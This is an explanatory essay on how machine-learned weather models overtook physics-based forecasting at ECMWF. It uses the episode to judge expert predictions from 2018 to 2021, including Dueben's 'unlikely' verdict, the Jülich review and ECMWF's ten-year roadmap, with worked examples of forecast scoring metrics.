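# Machine-learned weather prediction as a test of how well experts forecast AI progress

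## How weather forecasts are made and scored, and what it means to overtake them

Machine-learned weather prediction uses a model, usually a neural network, that has learned from past weather records how the atmosphere changes. It competes with numerical weather prediction (NWP), in which a computer solves the physical equations of the atmosphere, starting from an estimate of its present state. Meteorologists spent about seventy years refining NWP. Between 2018 and 2022, learned models went from crude experiments to matching and then beating the best physics-based forecasts. The episode is a good test of how well experts foresee AI progress because several had written down their expectations and weather services check every forecast against the weather that followed.

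The usual benchmark for new weather models is the physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which has issued forecasts to its member states since 1979. Research papers mostly use one of two IFS products: HRES, a single forecast on a fine grid, or ENS, a set of about fifty forecasts. According to ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide*, the name HRES lapsed in May 2026 and the same forecast is now called the "Ensemble Control Forecast", but nearly all the literature uses the old name.

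### The physics-based chain

Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, trace numerical forecasting to Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes. At the start of the twentieth century, the two proposed treating forecasting as a problem of mathematical physics, using the laws of motion and heat to calculate how the observed weather would change. Neither had a computer. A group in Princeton made the first computer calculations in 1950, on weather that had already happened, and forecasters in Stockholm produced the first real-time computer forecasts in 1954.

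A modern forecast begins with observations. ECMWF receives about 800 million a day and, after quality control, makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting model, the IFS, according to *From space to forecast* by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues. Most come from about 90 satellite instruments, and the rest come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. Satellites record radiation, from which software infers the temperature and humidity of the air.

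The equations need a value for wind, temperature, pressure and moisture at every point of a global grid, but measurements are too scattered to supply them all. Data assimilation fills the gaps by taking a recent short forecast as a first guess and adjusting it to the observations, weighting each source according to its likely error. ECMWF's version, in use since 1997, searches for a state of the atmosphere that fits the observations across a whole time window while obeying the physical laws in the forecast model. *GraphDOP* (2024), a paper on an experimental system that forecasts directly from observations without this step, reports that ECMWF's assimilation uses over 20 million observations in each 12-hour cycle, on a grid with points about 9 km apart and 137 vertical levels. Assimilation produces the analysis, which is the best estimate of the present state, based partly on measurements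 and partly on a forecast.

From the analysis the computer steps forward in time. The equations give the rate at which each quantity is changing at each point, but they have no exact solution that anyone can write down, so the model advances in small increments. Erfani (2026), in *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Weather Prediction*, gives the simplest form of such a step:

$$\psi(t+\Delta t) \approx \psi(t) + \frac{\partial \psi}{\partial t}\,\Delta t$$

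Here ψ is any forecast quantity, such as temperature, and Δt is the length of the step. If the equations show the air at some point warming by 0.6 °C an hour, a ten-minute step adds 0.1 °C. The model then recalculates every rate from the new state and takes another step. Working models use more stable schemes than this one, but the principle is the same. In 2015 ECMWF's highest-resolution model covered ten days in 1,440 ten-minute steps, calculated for two million columns of air.

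Many weather processes, such as thunderstorm clouds, gusts near the ground and the absorption of sunlight by droplets, are too small for the model's grid or take too much computation to calculate from first principles. The model instead estimates their net effect from the average conditions in each grid cell. These approximations, called parameterizations, feed heat, moisture and momentum back into the equations at every step. They contain empirical constants, so "physics-based" forecasting has always had a fitted, statistical component.

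Small errors in the analysis grow as the forecast runs, and beyond a certain lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks) a single run can be badly misleading. ECMWF and its American counterpart therefore began to run ensembles, or sets of forecasts, in 1992. ECMWF now makes one control forecast and 50 others, each with slightly altered starting conditions and model physics. If 35 of those 50 predict rain in a town, the raw estimate of the chance of rain is 70 per cent. Bauer and colleagues thought in 2015 that purely statistical methods were inadequate for estimating such probabilities and that many complete physical simulations were needed.

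The last step is post-processing, which *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* (Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues, 2021) describes as removing systematic errors and fitting coarse output to local conditions. Machine learning was already used for this. In *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times*, Kirkwood, Economou and colleagues (2021) trained an algorithm on the past errors of several physics-based models and used it to turn their forecasts of British road temperatures into probabilities. This use surprised few people, but whether a learned model could take over the core of the calculation was contested.

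### The learned step

A machine-learned model replaces the equations and the parameterizations with one function:

$$X_{t+\Delta t} = \mathcal{M}_{\theta}(X_t)$$

X is the whole state of the atmosphere on the grid, M is the neural network, and θ stands for its adjustable parameters, which can number in the millions. For ECMWF's own learned system, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), Δt is six hours. During training, software gives the network the state at some past moment, compares its output with the state six hours later, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. It repeats this across decades of past weather.

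To make a forecast, the operator gives the trained network today's analysis, takes the state it returns for six hours ahead, and feeds that back in. AIFS also takes the state six hours before the start. Forty passes cover ten days, and sixty cover the fifteen days of an AIFS forecast. ECMWF puts the running time at under a minute on a single graphics processor. But no equation ties the variables together, so the forecast wind may not quite match the forecast pressure. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues, 2023) describes the change as one from deduction to induction. An NWP forecast follows from physical laws, whereas a learned forecast is a plausible continuation given past weather. The paper also notes the worry that a learned model may fail on extremes absent from its training data.

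The learned step takes over only the middle of the chain. AIFS still starts from the analysis that ECMWF's physics-based assimilation produces.

### ERA5, the shared textbook

Developers nearly always train their models on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by applying one fixed assimilation system to decades of old observations. Keeping the system fixed prevents software upgrades from showing up as changes in the weather. ERA5 goes back to 1940 on a 31 km grid. Its fixed system is IFS cycle 41r2, the version in use in 2016 (ECMWF, *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026). Developers usually train on the years from 1979 because satellite data before then are scarce. ECMWF trained the single-forecast version of AIFS on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022, then fine-tuned it on its working analyses for 2016 to 2023.

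A physics-based model therefore helped produce the training data for the machine-learned models that compete with it. It supplied the first guess at every cycle, and its equations estimated conditions over oceans and deserts where few instruments report. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan note in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that the vast majority of learned systems depend on ECMWF for both their training data (ERA5) and their starting point (the IFS analysis).

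A network trained on ERA5 can outperform the 2016 IFS model used to produce it because it can learn some of the corrections that observations supply. At each cycle, new observations pull the reconstructed atmosphere back towards what really happened, so the sequence of states contains corrections that the model would have missed if it had run freely. Machine-learned and conventional forecasts both begin with physics-based work and differ in how they complete the forecast.

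### How forecasters keep score

Many of the comparisons use Z500, the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly half its value at sea level. That height is about 5.5 km, lower in cold troughs and higher in warm ridges, and its pattern shows the large-scale flow that steers weather systems. ECMWF has scored its Z500 forecasts since 1981, and WeatherBench, a public benchmark released in 2020 for learned models, uses it too. Z500 is smooth and comparatively easy to predict, so a model can do well on it and still do poorly on rain.

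The commonest measure of a single forecast is the root-mean-square error (RMSE). ECMWF's *Score definitions and requirements* sets out the form that weather services use:

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(x_{f,i}-x_{v,i})^2}{\sum_i w_i}}$$

At each grid point i, x_f is the forecast value, x_v is the value in the analysis for that time, and the weight w is the cosine of the latitude. The weighting keeps the crowded grid points near the poles from counting too much. For example, if the forecast height is off by 10 m at a point on the equator (weight 1) and by 40 m at a point at 60° north (weight 0.5), the weighted squared errors add up to 100 + 800 = 900. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 1.5, gives 600, and the square root is 24.5 m.

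Squaring the errors penalises large misses heavily. A forecast that puts a deep storm in slightly the wrong place is penalised twice, once where it put the storm and once where the storm went, so a blurred forecast with no sharp storm can score better. The average of an ensemble has a low RMSE for this reason, though the atmosphere could never be in that state. Developers often train their networks to minimise squared error, which encourages the same blurring.

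Anomaly correlation measures whether the pattern is right. ECMWF (2015) explains that seasonal variation would make a plain correlation between forecast and outcome misleadingly high, so the calculation first subtracts the long-term average for the place and season. With f′ for the forecast's departure from that average and v′ for the departure in the analysis, each less its own mean over the area, the score is

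$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, f'_i\, v'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i f_i'^2 \;\sum_i w_i v_i'^2}}$$

Suppose a forecast has departures of +60, 0 and −60 m at three equally weighted points. If the analysis shows +40, +20 and −60 m, the correlation is 6,000 divided by about 6,350, or 0.94. If the analysis instead shows the trough one point away, with departures of +60, −60 and 0 m, the correlation is 3,600 divided by 7,200, or 0.5. Forecasters treat 0.6 as the limit of usefulness and 0.8 as high accuracy. ECMWF reports that its control forecast typically drops to 0.6 at around day 8 or 9. Doubling every forecast departure would change the RMSE but not the correlation, so the two scores can rank two models differently.

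Ensembles need a score that takes account of their spread. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for M forecasts ŷ of an outcome y is, in the form that ECMWF's *A hydrologist's guide to the CRPS* gives,

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}|\hat y_j-y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}|\hat y_j-\hat y_k|$$

The first term is the average miss and the second is half the average distance between members. Lower scores are better, as with RMSE. If three members forecast 10, 12 and 14 °C and the temperature turns out to be 13 °C, the average miss is 1.67 and the spread term is 0.89, so the CRPS is 0.78 °C. If all three members forecast 12 °C, the score would be 1.00, the same as for a single forecast of 12 °C. Widening the ensemble to 2, 12 and 22 °C worsens the score to 2.56, because the average miss grows more than the spread term.

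### One day per decade

By these measures, NWP improved slowly and steadily. Bauer and colleagues found that forecasts three to ten days ahead had gained about one day of lead time per decade, so the six-day forecast of 2015 was as accurate as the five-day forecast of 2005. Simmons and Hollingsworth, in *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*, had measured about the same gain over the 1990s. The rate was similar over a longer period. According to The Irish Times' *Joining forces to improve weather forecasts* (2024), ECMWF's seven-day forecasts had become comparable to its five-day forecasts of 2000 and its three-day forecasts of 1980.

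The gain depended heavily on faster computers. A finer grid leaves less to approximate with parameterizations, but halving the spacing in all three dimensions takes eight times the processing power, as Kirkwood and colleagues point out. A finer grid also generally needs shorter time steps. Larger ensembles and better data assimilation use the same computers. ECMWF went from a 208 km grid to a 9 km one, roughly halving the spacing every eight years. Its computers went from 160 million operations a second in 1978 to 26 quadrillion in 2025 (Hawkins 2025, *Past, present, and future of HPC at ECMWF*), and their power consumption rose 32-fold.

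Bauer and colleagues estimated that computing power grew about tenfold every five years, which meant it grew a hundredfold in the time forecasts took to gain a day of skill. It is hard to say how much of that gain came from computing, since better physics, observations and assimilation all reinforce one another. Bauer and colleagues still worried about the dependence on computing, because they expected the next generation of forecasting systems to require 100 to 1,000 times more computation and about ten times the power, just when chips could no longer be counted on to improve at the old pace. They anticipated finer grids and better parameterizations, ensembles and use of observations. In 2015, someone extrapolating from the record had good reason to expect one more day of skill by 2025, and some reason to fear the gain would be smaller.

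### What counts as overtaking

People who say that AI has overtaken conventional forecasting may have any of three events in mind, and the events fell years apart.

One way to overtake existing weather forecasts is to get a better score in a research paper. The developers choose the variables, the lead times and the forecast they compare against, and the learned models of 2022 generally started from ERA5 data. That is reasonable for an experiment, but ERA5 is released about five days late, so nobody could have issued those forecasts in time to use them.

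Another is confirmation by an independent body under working conditions. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues at ECMWF ran the first such test in 2023, starting Pangu-Weather, a learned model from outside the organisation, from the same operational analysis as the IFS. ECMWF had a considerable stake in the IFS and none in Pangu-Weather, so a finding in Pangu-Weather's favour is more persuasive coming from ECMWF.

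The last is official service, in which an agency runs the model around the clock and its users can rely on the output. ECMWF took this step with the single-forecast version of AIFS on 25 February 2025. It still runs the IFS alongside AIFS, so a model can enter official service without replacing the existing one.

The overtaking date here means the date of the first paper in which a machine-learned model beats the best physics-based forecast on stated scores. The adoption lag is the time from that date to an agency's official, round-the-clock use of such a model. Dating the event by the paper suits a study of expert foresight because the experts were mostly judging what the technology could do, not how fast institutions would adopt it. It is also the choice most favorable to machine-learned models. The scores must be stated because the best physics-based forecast depends on which score is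 used. On Z500 anomaly correlation, ECMWF's ensemble average does as well at day 9 as an individual member does at day 7, so a model that beats a single forecast such as HRES may still trail the ensemble average. The first papers to report beating HRES across many variables date from 2022, so ECMWF's adoption lag is between two and a little over three years.

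## ECMWF's first neural network forecast and the verdict "unlikely", 2018–2020

Two ECMWF scientists, Peter Dueben and Peter Bauer, made one of the first attempts to forecast the world's weather with a neural network and no physical equations. Bauer had been lead author of the 2015 review that put NWP's progress at a day per decade. In *Challenges and design choices for global weather and climate models*, Dueben and Bauer (2018) allowed that models which solve the equations "may become obsolete". They called their network a toy and built it to identify the obstacles to a serious one, not to rival the IFS.

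### The 2018 experiment

Dueben and Bauer took 67,200 hourly global fields of Z500 from ERA5, covering January 2010 to August 2017. They put each field on a grid of 60 by 31 points, about 670 km apart at the equator. This represented the state of the atmosphere with 1,860 numbers, while the best weather models of the time used up to a billion.

The network received the heights at one hour, together with the time of day and year, and learned to predict the change over the next hour. To turn hourly changes into a forecast, Dueben and Bauer used a standard time-stepping formula, the third-order Adams–Bashforth scheme:

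$$Z_{n+1} = Z_n + \tfrac{1}{12}\left(23\,\Delta Z_n - 16\,\Delta Z_{n-1} + 5\,\Delta Z_{n-2}\right)$$

Here Z_n is the height field at hour n, and ΔZ_n is the hourly change that the network predicts from it. The formula carries the recent trend forward. If the last three predicted changes at one location are 1, 2 and 3 m, the height there rises by 3.5 m in the next hour. A five-day forecast took 120 of these steps.

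They tried two designs. A "global" network took all 1,860 points as input and predicted the change at every one. A "local" network took a square patch of at most 9 by 9 points and predicted the change only at the patch's centre, and they reused the same network for the rest of the map. The local design did much better, and the layer sizes in the paper suggest one reason, which is that it had far more training examples per weight. The global network had about 17 million weights and only 67,200 examples. The largest local network had about 29,000 weights and tens of millions of examples, since every patch of every field could serve as one.

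Forecasts from the networks with larger patches broke up into chequerboard patterns at the poles, even after Dueben and Bauer trained special networks for the polar rows. Holding the polar values fixed kept the runs stable for up to about two weeks. No version stayed stable for longer, and all of them lost skill after a couple of days.

Dueben and Bauer measured the errors by averaging over ten forecasts. The best local network beat persistence, the assumption that the map will not change, over the full five days. Early in that period, it also beat a run of the IFS on a very coarse grid. The global network barely improved on persistence, and neither network came near the accuracy of ECMWF's operational forecast. The exact scores deserve little weight because ten cases is a small sample and some of the dates fell inside the training period.

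Two failures influenced what the pair expected next. Adding a second variable, the air temperature near the ground, did not improve the Z500 forecasts, and networks trained to jump six hours or a day in one step had very limited success. The pair inferred that a finer grid would most likely need even shorter steps, as it does in NWP. They concluded that it would be "difficult for these models to compete with conventional models" in the medium range and beyond, and advised starting with short-range and perhaps regional forecasts. They also warned that small changes in the set-up might have improved the results a good deal.

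### Two other early networks

In 2018, Sebastian Scher of Stockholm University chose an easier target, the simulated weather of a highly simplified climate model. Weyn, Durran and Caruana (2019), in *Can Machines Learn to Predict Weather?*, report that Scher's network clearly beat the simple baselines. But the simulated weather had no seasons, and small errors did not grow in it as they do in the real atmosphere. Forecasts got slightly worse when Scher and his colleague Gabriele Messori added seasons, and much worse on a finer grid. According to slides from Stockholm University (2019), long runs were possible with the simplest model but became unstable with a seasonal cycle.

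Weyn and colleagues returned to real weather data. They used 24 years of reanalysis, where Dueben and Bauer had used under eight, and a finer grid of 2.5 degrees that covered only the Northern Hemisphere. They chose convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a map and are common in image recognition. The networks forecast in six-hour steps, which Dueben and Bauer had been unable to make work.

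Over three days these networks easily beat persistence, the long-term average, and the barotropic model, a simple physical model of the kind forecasters used in the 1950s. The barotropic model moves weather systems around but cannot make them much stronger or weaker, whereas the networks could, even with Z500 as their only input. The best version also received the thickness of a layer of air, a measure of its temperature, and its error was about 5 per cent lower than the others', so a second variable did help here. Its maps still looked like plausible weather after 14 days, but its forecasts were much less accurate than those of the operational American model that Weyn and colleagues compared it with, even though that model ran on a coarse grid of about one degree.

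### The verdict of 2020

In August 2020 Dueben, by then ECMWF's coordinator for machine learning, taught at an online summer school on computing for weather and climate. The slides, *Machine learning for weather and climate predictions*, amount to a recorded forecast. Dueben showed the 2018 network's output beside the real weather, invited the students to tell them apart, and then asked whether this was the future. The answer on the slide is "Unlikely…", with three reasons:

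- The simulations were unstable, and it was unclear how to make them obey conservation laws, such as the rule that air may move around but not appear or vanish.
- Nobody knew how to add complexity or to get the interactions between weather features right.
- Only about 40 years of data existed.

Just below, Dueben noted that there was "a lot of progress at the moment" and cited the work of Scher and Messori and of Weyn and colleagues. Another slide listed opinions on what machine learning would mean for NWP in ten years, from "no long-term effect" to the replacement of conventional models, with the comment that the range of uncertainty was still very large.

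Dueben gave the same verdict with shorter reasons in *Machine Learning for weather predictions at ECMWF* (2020), which explains why it is hard for learned models to compete: "Because our models are astonishing!" By October, in *Machine Learning at the ECMWF*, Dueben had limited the question to medium-range forecasts (a few days to about two weeks ahead) and softened the complaint that simulations were unstable, saying instead that they "change dynamics in long integrations".

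The forecast is hard to score because it gives no date or probability. If "replace" means switching off the physics-based system, the verdict still holds, since ECMWF runs the IFS alongside AIFS. But Dueben's reasons concern whether a learned model could forecast well enough to take over, and in that sense events contradicted the verdict in a little over two years.

Other experts were at least as doubtful. Tim Palmer, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of ensemble forecasting, thought it "extremely unlikely" that AI could completely replace NWP in the medium range. In *A Vision for Numerical Weather Prediction in 2030* (2020), he did not believe that AI would ever compete seriously at seven to ten days. Palmer and Dueben also co-wrote *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning in Weather and Climate Modelling* (Chantry, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), which calls replacing the whole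 model "Hard AI" and finds it "currently difficult to envisage" at medium range. The paper also reports that a workshop in Oxford in September 2019 discussed the matter at length without reaching consensus. The optimists there were mostly specialists in high-performance computing, who expected chips designed for deep learning to bring a large jump in computing power.

### Unstable runs and conservation laws

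Instability was a real obstacle, but researchers overcame it. *Improving data-driven global weather prediction using deep convolutional neural networks*, a 2020 follow-up led by Weyn, produced forecasts that were "indefinitely stable", partly because the training covered several consecutive steps instead of one. Later models used the same training method. This reason was therefore already weakening in the year Dueben gave it, which may be why the October wording is milder.

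The learned models that overtook the IFS did so without any general guarantee that they would obey conservation laws. Chantry (2024), in *Data-driven weather forecasts*, reports a test of Pangu-Weather in which wind and pressure balanced each other fairly well, though less well than in the IFS. Dueben had noted in the slides for the same summer-school talk that conservation is unimportant for forecasts of a couple of hours, because errors have no time to build up. His reasoning was sound, but the safe period turned out to be more than a week. The problem is more serious in climate simulations, which run for years. One response is to keep some of the physics. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (2024) describes a hybrid that joins learned components to a conventional core.

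### Adding complexity

The second reason still holds in part. It looked strong in 2018 because the only attempt to add a variable had failed. Dueben and Bauer also thought a competitive network would need at least as many degrees of freedom (separately varying numbers) as a conventional model, a requirement that proved far too strict. According to Chantry, a typical learned model has five variables on about 13 levels, plus a few at the surface. On the usual quarter-degree grid, that is roughly 70 million numbers, less than a tenth of the billion that Dueben gave for a conventional model. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's model of December 2022, was no more skilful with 37 levels than with 13.

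The inference about time steps was also wrong. The learned models of 2022 had grids more than twenty times finer than the 2018 toy model's, and most took six-hour steps. By 2023 Dueben was pointing this out in talks. In the slides for *Machine learning to make Earth observations ever more important*, he compared GraphCast's six-hour step with a conventional model's 600-second step.

Lessig (2024), in *Machine learning for weather prediction*, an ECMWF course, notes that a range of network architectures reach similar scores, so success did not depend on finding one clever design either. On a slide from August 2020, Dueben asked how to build a three-dimensional network for the irregular grids that weather models use, gave the solution as "???", and added that graph neural networks might be the way. GraphCast and the early versions of AIFS were graph neural networks.

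The remaining gap is in the level of detail. Lessig points out that learned models still produced fewer quantities than a forecasting service needs. *Introduction to AI Weather Models* (2026), from the German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ), describes refining a global grid from 25 km to 1 km as challenging for the transformer, one of the main types of network in use. Conventional models have run globally at close to 1 km, at least in experiments, and Dueben's 2020 slides include one with a 1.45 km grid.

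### Forty years of data

Learned models overtook NWP despite the shortage of data. GraphCast learned from about 40 years of past weather, the amount Dueben had called too little. NZ Herald quotes ECMWF's Matthew Chantry as saying that GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's own system on many scores.

Palmer had made the fullest argument that the data could not be enough. By one estimate, it would take 10³⁰ years of records to find two days on which the weather over the whole Northern Hemisphere matched to within observational error, so a learned model would fail if it worked by looking up the most similar past day. Palmer also argued that the small features that decide how a forecast turns out account for little of the total variation in past weather, so a network trained on limited data would tend to miss them.

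Neither point held up against the later scores. The first was wrong about what a network has to learn. A front over the Atlantic in 1987 and another over the Pacific in 2003 are both examples of how fronts move, even if the rest of the hemisphere looked quite different on the two days. There are therefore far more useful examples than the 10,000 or so days that Chantry, Christensen and colleagues counted. The local network of 2018 had already made use of this, and its advantage over the global one was a clue that days were the wrong thing to count. There was another clue in 2019, when Weyn and colleagues cited Scher and Messori's finding that more than 100 years of simulated weather brought little further benefit, and took it as a sign that the existing record might be enough for substantial progress.

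Data is still scarce at fine scales. DKRZ notes that high-resolution training data are huge in volume but cover only a few years.

### Judging a method by its first small versions

A prototype can do badly because the method cannot do the job, or because this particular build was small, crude or short of data. Nobody can tell which from the score alone. The 2018 network had one variable, under eight years of data when about forty existed, a simple type of network, and training on single steps. Within two years, Weyn's group had changed all of these. Dueben's reasons treated current limits as lasting ones. "It is unknown how to increase complexity" accurately described the state of knowledge in 2020, but it was weak evidence about 2022. The shortage of data looked like the firmest of the three reasons, because satellite observations cannot be collected for past decades, yet it mattered least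 to the scores.

The improvement between versions was better evidence than the faults of any single version. In 2018 the best network could beat persistence and, briefly, a very coarse IFS. A year later a network comfortably beat the kind of model used in the first computer forecasts, and a year after that the networks' runs were stable. Dueben mentioned this progress but gave it less weight than the faults.

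Even so, "unlikely" was reasonable in August 2020. Chantry, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues recall in *The rise of machine learning in weather forecasting* (2023) that the learned models of those years were about as skilful as the IFS run on a grid of around 200 km. ECMWF had needed over three decades to go from a grid like that to its operational 9 km grid. Three data points from toy models were weak evidence that newcomers would match that progress in two years. An event with a 20 per cent chance is unlikely, but such events still happen one time in five. Palmer's "extremely unlikely" and "ever" are harder to defend, since informed people had already disagreed at the 2019 workshop.

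ECMWF's decision is more open to criticism than the verdict behind it. According to Chantry, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues, ECMWF preliminarily concluded that learned forecasts had little chance of becoming operational and were therefore "not a wise investment" of its resources. Yet even a one-in-ten chance could have justified a small team, because Weyn and colleagues had trained their networks in six to eight hours on a consumer graphics card, and a successful network could produce forecasts with a tiny fraction of the usual computing power. But skilled staff were scarcer than graphics cards, and using machine learning to speed up or correct parts of the IFS looked like a safer use of their time. Bauer (2024), in *What if?*, wrote that developments had since departed strongly from the strategies that forecasting centres had set only a few years earlier.

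## Two long-range judgements of 2021: a research review and ECMWF's ten-year roadmap

Early in 2021 two groups published longer and more careful judgements than Dueben's slides. On 26 January ECMWF released a ten-year roadmap for machine learning, with Dueben as lead author. *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*, a review by eight researchers at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, followed about three weeks later. Neither group said when a learned model might overtake the IFS, but both made narrower claims, some of which later events have settled.

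### The Jülich review

Schultz and colleagues, the Jülich group, asked whether deep learning (neural networks with many layers) could take over the whole forecasting chain, including data assimilation and post-processing. The system would take in observations and produce finished products, such as a rain map or a temperature curve for one town. They thought this task suited deep learning better than replacing the forecast model alone. A network trained to turn measurements into products could do without the grid and numerical operators that a conventional model needs to solve equations. They expected such a system to have no built-in bias, since it would learn to reproduce the final target directly. It might also save computing, but they thought it impossible to predict how much, if any.

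Schultz and colleagues criticised some of the evidence on both sides. They wrote that some researchers had tried simple networks that were clearly unfit for weather data, then used the poor results to discredit neural networks in general. They also found several studies that were too optimistic because they had chosen their test data at random. Developers can do this in image recognition, but weather hardly changes from one hour to the next, so a random test set is full of near copies of the training data and a network can score well by memorising. Schultz and colleagues recommended splitting the record into blocks much longer than the time over which weather stays similar.

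Most of the review concerns obstacles. Weather combines processes of very different size and speed. Sea ice may hardly change during a forecast, yet its slower variations affect the weather nearby and far away. Relations between variables also shift. On a summer day the lower air mixes and temperatures at different heights rise and fall together, while on a winter night the layers can be almost independent. Thunderstorm cells form and vanish well within a forecast period. Conventional models predict them with some skill because other variables indicate when storms are possible. The group believed that a network would need specially calculated inputs or built-in physical rules to do this.

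Extremes are rare by definition, which leaves little data for training a network. Any one place in Germany has fewer than ten episodes per decade of rain heavier than 25 mm an hour. The evidence on how much this mattered was mixed. One study the group cited found that complex networks handled extremes worse than classical statistics did, while another found that a learned model captured them well without special training.

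A network that read raw observations would also have to handle missing values and instruments whose errors drift over the years. Existing assimilation systems contain a great deal of code for these problems.

One worry was that a network might pick up a coincidence in the data and produce forecasts that break physical laws. Schultz and colleagues also argued for constraints on efficiency grounds, because a network that has to conserve mass does not need parameters and training time to learn that rule. But they thought meteorologists overrated the physical consistency of conventional forecasts. Numerical approximations do not always conserve mass or energy exactly, and post-processing then adjusts the output without regard to physics. Some of the standards people applied to machine-learned forecasts might therefore be habits from working with numerical models.

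The last obstacle was estimating uncertainty. Weather services rely on ensembles for this, but deep-learning researchers seldom used them because they took so much computation. The group could cite only small trials, such as probabilistic wind forecasts up to three hours ahead.

Researchers in other fields had partial solutions to many of these problems, but no system could handle all of them together. Schultz and colleagues therefore called it "not inconceivable" that numerical models would one day become obsolete, but said that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" first. They wrote that the question of whether deep learning would replace most or all of the current systems "cannot be answered at this point".

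### How the review's claims turned out

Many of the outcomes below come from *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction*, a history ECMWF published in 2025 for its fiftieth anniversary.

| Claim in the review | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark datasets would speed up progress | WeatherBench appeared in 2020, and learned models caught up with the IFS in 2022 | Fits, but the cause is unproven |
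| Success would hinge on physical constraints in the network's design | The models that overtook the IFS had no general guarantee of obeying conservation laws | Wrong for the medium range |
| Replacing the whole chain suits deep learning better than replacing the model alone | Replacing the model alone worked first; in 2025 ECMWF's observation-to-forecast prototype still trailed the IFS | Wrong so far |
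| A learned system would probably consist of several networks, each with its own products | GraphCast and AIFS forecast all their variables with one network | Wrong so far |
| Much work remained before learned forecasts could match ensembles on uncertainty | ECMWF put a learned ensemble into service in July 2025 | Right, and the work took about four years |

Schultz and colleagues had complained that weather research largely lacked benchmarks, with WeatherBench as the notable exception. The 2026 review *AI for atmosphere–ocean sciences* credits shared benchmarks with driving progress in image recognition and recommends more of them for weather. Benchmarks plausibly help, since a public dataset with a stated score lets outsiders compete without learning a forecasting centre's file formats. But better network designs and faster chips arrived in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much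 WeatherBench contributed.

The review itself contains the reason the claim about physical constraints failed. Schultz and colleagues noted that a learned system would be only as consistent as its training data unless its designers added constraints. The physics behind ERA5 keeps its wind, pressure and temperature fairly well balanced, and networks trained on it learned much of that balance. In slides from January 2025 published by GEWEX (2025), an international research programme on the water and energy cycles, the presenter asked whether learned models could represent physical consistency and answered "Yes". Constraints were not necessary for success, but they can still be useful. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, the paper on a hybrid with a physical core, reports a better CRPS than the best physics-based ensembles.

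The third claim went wrong because of the training data. Anyone replacing only the forecast model could train on ERA5's complete grids. According to the GEWEX slides, no comparable dataset exists for raw observations, and the record becomes sparser further back in time. The Jülich group regarded the grid as a leftover from numerical modelling, but it greatly helped the people training networks. ECMWF considers it likely that learned systems will eventually cover every step, so the claim may yet prove right about the end point, though it was a poor guide to what would come first.

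The group's refusal to guess about computing looks overcautious. ECMWF estimates that the new models cut the energy needed for the forecast step by a factor of roughly 1,000. They could finish a ten-day forecast in a couple of minutes on one graphics processor, while the IFS took about half an hour on around 50 nodes of a supercomputer. However, that comparison leaves out training and data assimilation, and Schultz and colleagues had insisted that a fair comparison include the entire workflow.

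Whether the "fundamental breakthroughs" sentence was right depends on the goal. The review was about the whole chain, and in 2025 learned systems had still not matched the conventional one there, so for that goal the sentence stands. If the goal is to replace the forecast model alone, Huawei's Pangu-Weather paper came only 21 months after the review. ECMWF describes the papers of 2022 as broadly following the problem that Dueben and Bauer had set up in 2018, with new methods. The first was by Ryan Keisler, who had no affiliation and built on earlier uses of graph neural networks in science. That looks more like skilful borrowing than a series of fundamental breakthroughs, but "breakthrough" has no agreed threshold, and each new design could be called one. Martin Schultz has accepted the result. In a talk titled *Is there an end to deep learning for weather and climate?* (Schultz, 2024), he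 showed a timeline of AI that included the first AI weather forecast to surpass an operational model.

### ECMWF's roadmap and its thirteen milestones

*Machine learning at ECMWF: A roadmap for the next 10 years* had eleven authors, including Bauer. ECMWF intended it to coordinate many scattered projects and said it was not a scientific work plan. Most of the difficulties it describes are practical. Weather models were written in Fortran and ran on conventional processors, while machine-learning tools were written in Python and ran best on graphics processors. Know-how was concentrated in a few people. Some meteorologists were "defensive" and saw the new methods as a threat to their work.

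The milestones follow from that diagnosis:

| Due | Milestone |
|---|---|
| Early 2021 | ECMWF holds at least one machine-learning conference a year |
| Mid-2021 | A network links experts in the member states, who comment on the roadmap |
| Third quarter of 2021 | ECMWF has enough graphics processors or similar hardware |
| End of 2021 | Staff can use machine-learning software on ECMWF's main computers |
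| End of 2021 | A machine-learning team works across the organisation |
| Early 2022 | A training course for users in the member states |
| Mid-2022 | At least four published benchmark datasets |
| Third quarter of 2022 | Machine learning helps to check and use data from internet-connected devices |
| End of 2022 | Tenders for Copernicus, the EU's Earth-observation programme, involve machine learning |
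| First half of 2023 | One documented workflow, from fetching data to running a trained network inside the IFS |
| Second half of 2023 | At least five machine-learning applications in operational use |
| 2024 | Machine-learning tasks count as benchmarks when ECMWF buys a supercomputer |
| 2025 | At least two learned components speed up the conventional model in operational forecasts |

Most of these concern people, equipment and data. Only a few would change how ECMWF makes a forecast, and in each of those, machine learning assists the conventional system. The preparation was still useful. ECMWF held its first course on machine learning for weather forecasting in 2022, and a free online course the following year attracted more than 9,000 registrations from 159 countries.

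The roadmap sets no scientific milestones. ECMWF explained that "it would not be credible to quantify breakthroughs", because machine-learning solutions would be integrated with conventional tools, and that there were too many application areas to discuss one by one. The first reason depends on networks being used within conventional systems, but some networks went on to make the whole forecast themselves. When a network corrects one part of the IFS, it is hard to say in advance how much the forecast will improve. A network that makes the whole forecast can be scored directly, so ECMWF could have estimated when one might match the IFS on, say, five-day Z500. Even a wide range of dates would have been credible enough and more informative than giving no estimate.

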